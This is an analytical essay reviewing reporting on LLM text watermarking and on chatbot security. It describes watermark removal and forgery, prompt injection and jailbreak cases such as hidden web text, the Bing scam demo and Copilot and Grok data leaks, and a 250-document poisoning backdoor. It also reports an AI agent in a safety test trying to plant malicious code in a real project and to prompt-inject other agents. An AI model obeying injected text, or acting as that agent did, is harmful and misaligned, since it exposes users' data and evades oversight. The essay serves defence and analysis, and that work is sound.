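In October 2024 Heikkilä covered Google DeepMind's release of SynthID for text as free software. João Gante, an engineer at Hugging Face, told MIT Technology Review that he hoped watermarking would become the standard. Columbia Journalism Review repeated his remark in an article.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes how SynthID chooses each token through a knockout tournament. A secret key and the last four tokens determine random scores for every token in the vocabulary, one for each round. The model draws several candidates, for example eight, according to its usual probabilities. The program pairs them off, and the candidate with the higher score in each pair advances to the next round. The final winner becomes the next token. A detector with the same key calculates a text's average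 score, which is higher if SynthID chose its tokens.

With two candidates in each match, SynthID leaves each word's probability unchanged when averaged over the random scores, unlike the green-list bonus, which changes the probabilities. Google can set SynthID to use more candidates per match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but somewhat lowers the quality of the text.

Google tested whether users would notice the watermark by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Across about 20 million responses, users' thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and their thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, and neither was statistically significant. A smaller test, in which raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side, found no difference either.

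The trial was huge, but it measured only whether people liked the answers, not whether the mark can be found or removed. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran it with the setting that keeps quality the same by design, and published only totals. The result mainly confirms that the method behaves in a real product as the mathematics predicts.

Their own tests of SynthID on two open models showed weaker results for detection. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, they caught 39 percent of watermarked passages of 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent of those with 400. For computer code, the detector did little better than chance. The Maryland team had caught nearly all its 200-token passages with far fewer false alarms. Different models and a simple detector may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from leaving the probabilities unchanged. Better models could widen the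 gap because, as Dathathri and colleagues note, they tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for a watermark.

### Can watermarks curb deception?

If AI companies watermark what their models write, the watermark survives editing, and nobody else can fake it, then a teacher or a social media platform can identify AI-generated text. That makes it harder to pass off such text as human, though all three conditions are open to dispute.

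Companies have a commercial reason not to use watermarks. OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT by about 2023 but did not release it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, which cites the Wall Street Journal, nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users said in a company survey that the technology would put them off. A law that requires every company to use watermarks removes the fear of losing customers to a rival without one. It does much less about open models, which a propagandist who expects checks will use because anyone can run them on their own computer with the watermark switched off.

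Even companies that cooperate each have their own key, so a detector for one company's text can't identify another's. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, notes that text still has no common standard, so anyone checking a text needs several detectors. Images are a little further along, since Google and OpenAI both use SynthID for them, as Android Authority reported in August 2026.

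Researchers have also had a more theoretical dispute about whether watermarks can survive editing. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) argue that it is impossible to make a "strong" watermark, meaning one that resists every attacker who has limited computing power and wants to keep the quality of the text. Their proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a text is good, even without being able to write one as good, and that the same prompt has many good answers. The second assumption is hard to avoid, because a watermark requires a choice of words. Edelman, Zhang and Barak expect the first to become easier to meet as AI improves.

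In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested how well attacks of this type work in practice. The attacks removed the watermark 26 percent of the time, but this fell to 10 percent once people checked that the text was still good. Automated judges of quality were right in only 77 percent of cases, which weakens the proof's assumption that an attacker can tell good text from bad.

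This shows that in 2025 the proof's assumptions did not hold well enough to make the attack reliable. It doesn't refute the proof, which applies only if those assumptions hold. The 26 percent figure covers one type of attack, so it isn't an upper limit on removal, and the ETH Zürich team had done far better with another type.

*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) concludes that "reasonable effort" is enough to remove a watermark, a conclusion that fits its data better than its headline percentages do. Those percentages look similar to the earlier results. The best attack removed the mark from 14 percent of SynthID texts and 23 percent of texts marked with Unigram, a variant of the green-list method that keeps the same lists throughout. But the researchers counted an attack on Unigram as successful only if $z$ fell below zero, and even unmarked text averages just −0.52. The best attack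 cut the average $z$ from 8.43 to 0.93 and left no text above 3.54, so a detector with the Maryland threshold of 4 would have missed every one. The SynthID figure has the same problem, because the researchers set the threshold at 0.5, roughly the expected score for unmarked text.

Forgery gets less attention, but it may do more damage. If someone can put a company's watermark on text its model never wrote, a detector could wrongly flag a student's work as AI-generated or attribute a fake statement to a chatbot. The 2026 survey of threats cites research that found that watermarks that better withstand editing are also easier to forge. One reason is that a watermark that survives small changes will also survive when someone inserts a false sentence into the marked text.

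A text can also carry the mark when no one has forged it or tried to deceive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could leave an AI signature in them. Anthropic replies that light proofreading adds too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected. It concedes that a translation carries the full mark, since Claude chooses every word, and that the mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

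Watermarks are therefore most useful against people who don't try to hide their use of AI, such as a student who pastes in an essay unchanged. There are probably many such people. Watermarks help least against organised disinformation, which worries lawmakers more.

### What Article 50 requires

In her March 2024 article on the ETH Zürich attacks, Heikkilä wrote that the AI Act "will require developers to watermark AI-generated content". *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the relevant rule, Article 50(2), in full. Companies must ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The rule exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter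 the user's input.

The paragraph does not mention watermarks, so Heikkilä's wording was too specific. A company can mark an image with C2PA metadata, for instance, but plain text has few alternatives to watermarking. A company could keep a record of everything its model writes and compare texts against it, but Dathathri and colleagues point out that this raises privacy concerns. In practice, her prediction has largely come true. Anthropic says it introduced its text watermark, a version of SynthID, to comply with the Act. The company applies it worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit it to Europe.

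Article 50 also requires those who publish AI content to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Special rules apply to art and satire, and to text that a human editor takes responsibility for.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output. The maximum fine for breaking the marking rule is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

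On 10 June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out the practical details. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, signatories will have a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board are to assess whether the code is adequate. Under the code, watermarking is one acceptable technique, and signatories commit to providing a means of detection.

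Some users cancelled their subscriptions over Anthropic's announcement in August. A tool meant to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it works. The most common complaint was that watermarks make code worse. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, the share of working programs fell by 3.1 percentage points on one model and did not fall on the other. The watermark made no measurable difference to prose.

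Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarises a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code. She said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed a threshold with the big providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. That may resolve the concern about quality, but at that length Nemecek and colleagues could find the watermark in only 39 percent of passages.

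Nobody outside the companies can say whether the deployed watermarks do better. Anthropic has not disclosed how strongly it applies the mark, or whether it switches the mark off where the next word is nearly certain. It says the mark can't be traced to a user, but a company could trace text by giving each customer a separate key, and outsiders could not tell whether it had. Anthropic promised a public detection service in August. Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* on 20 November that most people still could not test a text for Claude's mark.

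## Prompt injection and other chatbot security risks

Heikkilä's reporting on chatbot security was mostly about what attackers can do by tampering with the text a chatbot reads. MIT Technology Review published her main article on the subject, *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*, in April 2023. She wrote that language models were "ridiculously easy to misuse" and that there was no known fix.

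### Four kinds of attack

The article covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. People on sites like Reddit had made a hobby of jailbreaking ChatGPT, and had got it to endorse conspiracy theories and suggest shoplifting.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into an application that someone else built on the model. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier mentions a person who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for $1. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the text in a web page or an email and waits for a model to read it.

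Data poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. An attacker plants material in the training data to change how the finished model behaves.

| Attack | Who attacks | Who is harmed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | the user | the company, and anyone the user harms with the output | during a chat |
| Direct prompt injection | someone using an application | mainly the application's developer | during a chat |
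| Indirect prompt injection | an outsider who wrote something the model reads | mainly the user | when the model reads the page or email |
| Data poisoning | an outsider who plants training material | anyone who later relies on the model | before or during training |

Heikkilä described jailbreaking as something people do through prompt injection. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" and whom she quotes in the article, distinguishes the two. Willison (2024) complained in a blog post that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definition, under which an attack is prompt injection only if it mixes untrusted text with a trusted prompt from the developer. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command.

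Jailbreaking and prompt injection require different defences. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. But a request to forward an email is harmful only when it comes from the wrong person, so a model that nobody can jailbreak could still leak its user's emails.

Heikkilä's usage was common in 2023. Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which also counts getting around content restrictions as prompt injection. Schneier does the same in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*. Sander Schulhoff, who runs a large contest in attacking models, wrote in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) that he had regarded jailbreaks as a subset of prompt injection until a discussion involving Willison and Greshake changed his mind. The looser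 wording did little harm to Heikkilä's article, because she gave indirect injection its own section and called it a "far bigger problem".

### Why a model can't tell orders from reading matter

A language model receives a single stream of text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and the web page it is summarising. Developers label each part by its origin and train the model to follow instructions in some parts and treat others only as information. But the labels are in the same stream, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

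Schneier compares this to the telephone network of the 1960s. People could make free calls by playing a certain tone into an AT&T pay phone, because the network carried its control signals on the same channel as voices. AT&T sometimes changed the tones or tried to keep them secret, but only a new system that moved the control signals to a separate channel ended the trick for good.

Nobody knows how to fix a language model that way, because its usefulness depends on reacting to what it reads. If a user asks an assistant to deal with an email, and the email requests a copy of an invoice, the user probably wants the assistant to send it. The assistant therefore can't ignore every instruction it finds in an email, and has to judge which ones its user would want it to follow.

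### The examples and the argument

Heikkilä's first example was harmless. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added a note in white text to his online biography, where software could read it but visitors couldn't see it. In the note, he asked Bing's chatbot to mention a cow. GPT-4 later wrote a biography of him that listed several awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows".

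In his test, Greshake hid a prompt on a website he had made and opened the site in Microsoft's Edge browser, which had the Bing chatbot built in. The chatbot then posed as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products and tried to get the user's credit card details. Heikkilä wrote that the user only had to visit the site. *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (Willison, 2023) quotes a description of the demonstration, according to which the user must also have allowed the chatbot to see open web pages.

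Both men used their own web pages for the attacks, so nobody lost any money. The tests prove that a stranger's web page could steer a leading chatbot, but they don't show how reliably it could do so or how many users would have typed in a card number.

For data poisoning, Heikkilä relied on Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, and his colleagues at Google, Nvidia and the start-up Robust Intelligence. She reported that they had bought web domains for $60 and filled them with images of their choice, which then ended up in large training sets. In the study's abstract, the team claimed only that it could have poisoned 0.01 percent of a set such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for that price. The team found no sign that anyone had actually carried out such an attack.

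Drawing on these cases, she argued that models are open to attack because they follow instructions, which is also what makes them useful. Companies are connecting them to the web, email and calendars, which will expose them to hostile text and give them access to information worth stealing. Because no fix exists, she considered widespread harm likely. Tramèr called the prospect "pretty much a disaster from a security and privacy perspective".

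The conclusion also depends on criminals finding the method worth the effort when they already have ordinary phishing, which is cheap and works on people directly. Tramèr touched on this when he said that chatbots in search engines would give attackers a strong economic incentive to poison data. Otherwise, the article assumes that attackers would be interested.

### What the companies replied

OpenAI had said that it added known jailbreaks to ChatGPT's training data and used other chatbots to attack ChatGPT and find weaknesses. Heikkilä called this a "never-ending battle" because a new jailbreak appeared for every fix. OpenAI and Google declined to comment when she asked how they were fixing the security gaps. Microsoft said it was monitoring how people might misuse its products, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led its AI security work, admitted that there was "no silver bullet at this point".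 He didn't say whether Microsoft had found any indirect prompt injection before it launched Bing's chatbot.

In October 2023 she returned to the subject in a newsletter, *Why Big Tech's bet on AI assistants is so risky*, which the site AIPressRoom reposted. By then, Google had connected its chatbot Bard to Gmail and Google Docs, ChatGPT was about to get web search, and Meta was adding chatbots to WhatsApp and Instagram. Heikkilä argued that the companies were exposing millions of people to scams and hacks "on a massive scale".

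She asked all three about their defences. Meta didn't reply in time, and OpenAI would not comment on the record. Google confirmed that prompt injection was unsolved and said it used spam filters, specially trained models and teams of testers to catch attacks. Willison (2023) noted in *Hacking Google Bard* that, by 4 November, researchers had shown an attack that exploited Bard's new access to personal documents. A document that someone shared with the user could make Bard leak earlier parts of the conversation. Google said it had fixed the problem.

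### The 2026 paper on role confusion

The best later evidence that the flaw is basic comes from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. The paper examines how models keep track of who is speaking. The researchers placed identical passages of web text under five labels: the developer, the user, the model's reasoning, its answer and outside material. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the labels' effects on the model.

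Next, they took real messages from users and labelled them as outside material. If the labels had worked as intended, the classifier should have stopped classifying the messages as user text. Across four open models, it still gave them an average probability of 76 to 88 percent of being user text, because the models relied on how the text sounded.

This confusion also predicted which attacks would succeed. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to send out a private file by hiding a command in a web page. The success rate rose from 2 percent when the model's internal activity suggested least strongly that the command came from the user to 70 percent when it suggested this most strongly.

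Will Douglas Heaven, a colleague from Heikkilä's time at MIT Technology Review, covered the paper for the magazine in *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (2026). He opened with the researchers' claim that making language models fully secure is impossible, but the paper contains no proof of this and lists how to build reliable boundaries between roles as an open question. In a conclusion quoted by Schneier in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), the researchers expect a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to perceive roles properly. Narayanan had made the same whack-a-mole comparison in Heikkilä's article three years earlier.

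The researchers looked inside only four open models of moderate size, and the models they attacked dated from 2025. However, they told Heaven that they had since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. So Heikkilä's premise holds for the way companies build language models today, but no one knows whether it will hold for every future design.

### Harder targets and tighter limits

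The flaw itself still has "no known fix". Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems" secure against these attacks. But attacks have become much harder to carry out. Tramèr told Heaven that current defences work "pretty well" and that leading models are "much harder to prompt-inject now", though he wasn't sure this would be enough for highly sensitive uses. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, an ordinary injection in a web page succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on all but one model. A less familiar attack, which imitated the model's own reasoning, raised that to between 56 and 70 percent.

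Willison describes two other encouraging tests from 2026. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to try to make his AI assistant reveal a secret by emailing it, and about 6,000 attempts failed. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its programming agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", where software checks the agent's actions before they run. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models.

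If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent despite no successes (3 divided by 720, a common rule of thumb for 95 percent confidence). The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so they were probably not independent, which makes the uncertainty larger. An attacker who sends a million emails could succeed even if the rate were much lower. Real attackers also adapt, and Ye and colleagues cite research in which human testers nearly always broke through the defenses of models with almost perfect scores on standard tests.

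Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he says works 80 percent of the time. Willison first classified it as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it was something else, because the model runs a harmful file without detecting the threat rather than following a hidden instruction.

The other approach is to assume that a model will sometimes be fooled and to limit the damage. Willison warns developers about a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, added to ChatGPT in 2026, restricts the third. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answer, but the mode makes it much harder for them to get private data out.

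Such limits work only if they have no gaps. Anthropic restricted which web addresses Claude could open so that a hostile page could not make it send data to an attacker. Ayush Paul found an exception and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception. Preventing data theft also does not protect against an instruction to delete files.

Asking users to approve each step does not reliably stop dangerous commands. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August, 1,053 paid testers each got one clearly dangerous command to approve during a session, and only 13.6 percent refused. The company calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those commands.

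### How few documents can poison a model

Heikkilä wrote that repetition strengthens an association in a model, so an attacker with enough examples could influence its behaviour "forever". In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. Larger models were not safer from this attack, because the number stayed roughly the same from the smallest model tested to the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much text.

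This makes the danger Tramèr described more plausible, since anyone could publish 250 web pages. But making a model produce gibberish is easy and fairly harmless. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots have. The study also doesn't show whether so few documents could make a model do something subtler, such as write insecure code, or whether the effect would persist after the further training that chatbots get before release.

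### Harm on record

Companies have connected models to far more than email since 2023, as Heikkilä expected, and attacks have followed. A month after her article, Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* described the first attack he had seen in the wild against a ChatGPT plugin, in which someone had added instructions to a video's transcript. By July 2026, attacks were coming much faster. According to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026), four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

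The same month, Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into new documents, allowing the instructions to spread from file to file. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix, but Willison found none that covered the whole class of attack. In August, researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a password from a user's inbox, and another team extracted users' chats from Elon Musk's Grok. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that the Grok attack still worked two months after the researchers told the company.

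Researchers produced all of these 2026 cases, but criminals have started using prompt injection too. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. The hidden text is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show how many agents have paid.

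In late July, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 with some safeguards switched off and access to the live internet. The AI agent tried to slip malicious code into a real software project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the test. One of its methods was a prompt injection aimed at other programming agents. The institute said that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

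The recorded harm is therefore much smaller than "disaster" suggests. Some harm may be missing from the record, because a user whose assistant leaks an email may never find out, but theft on the scale Heikkilä warned of would be hard to hide for three years. Better defences probably explain part of the gap, and some of the rest may be because ordinary phishing still works. Willison had predicted that programming agents would fail catastrophically in 2026, in a disaster comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In August this had still not happened, and he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year.
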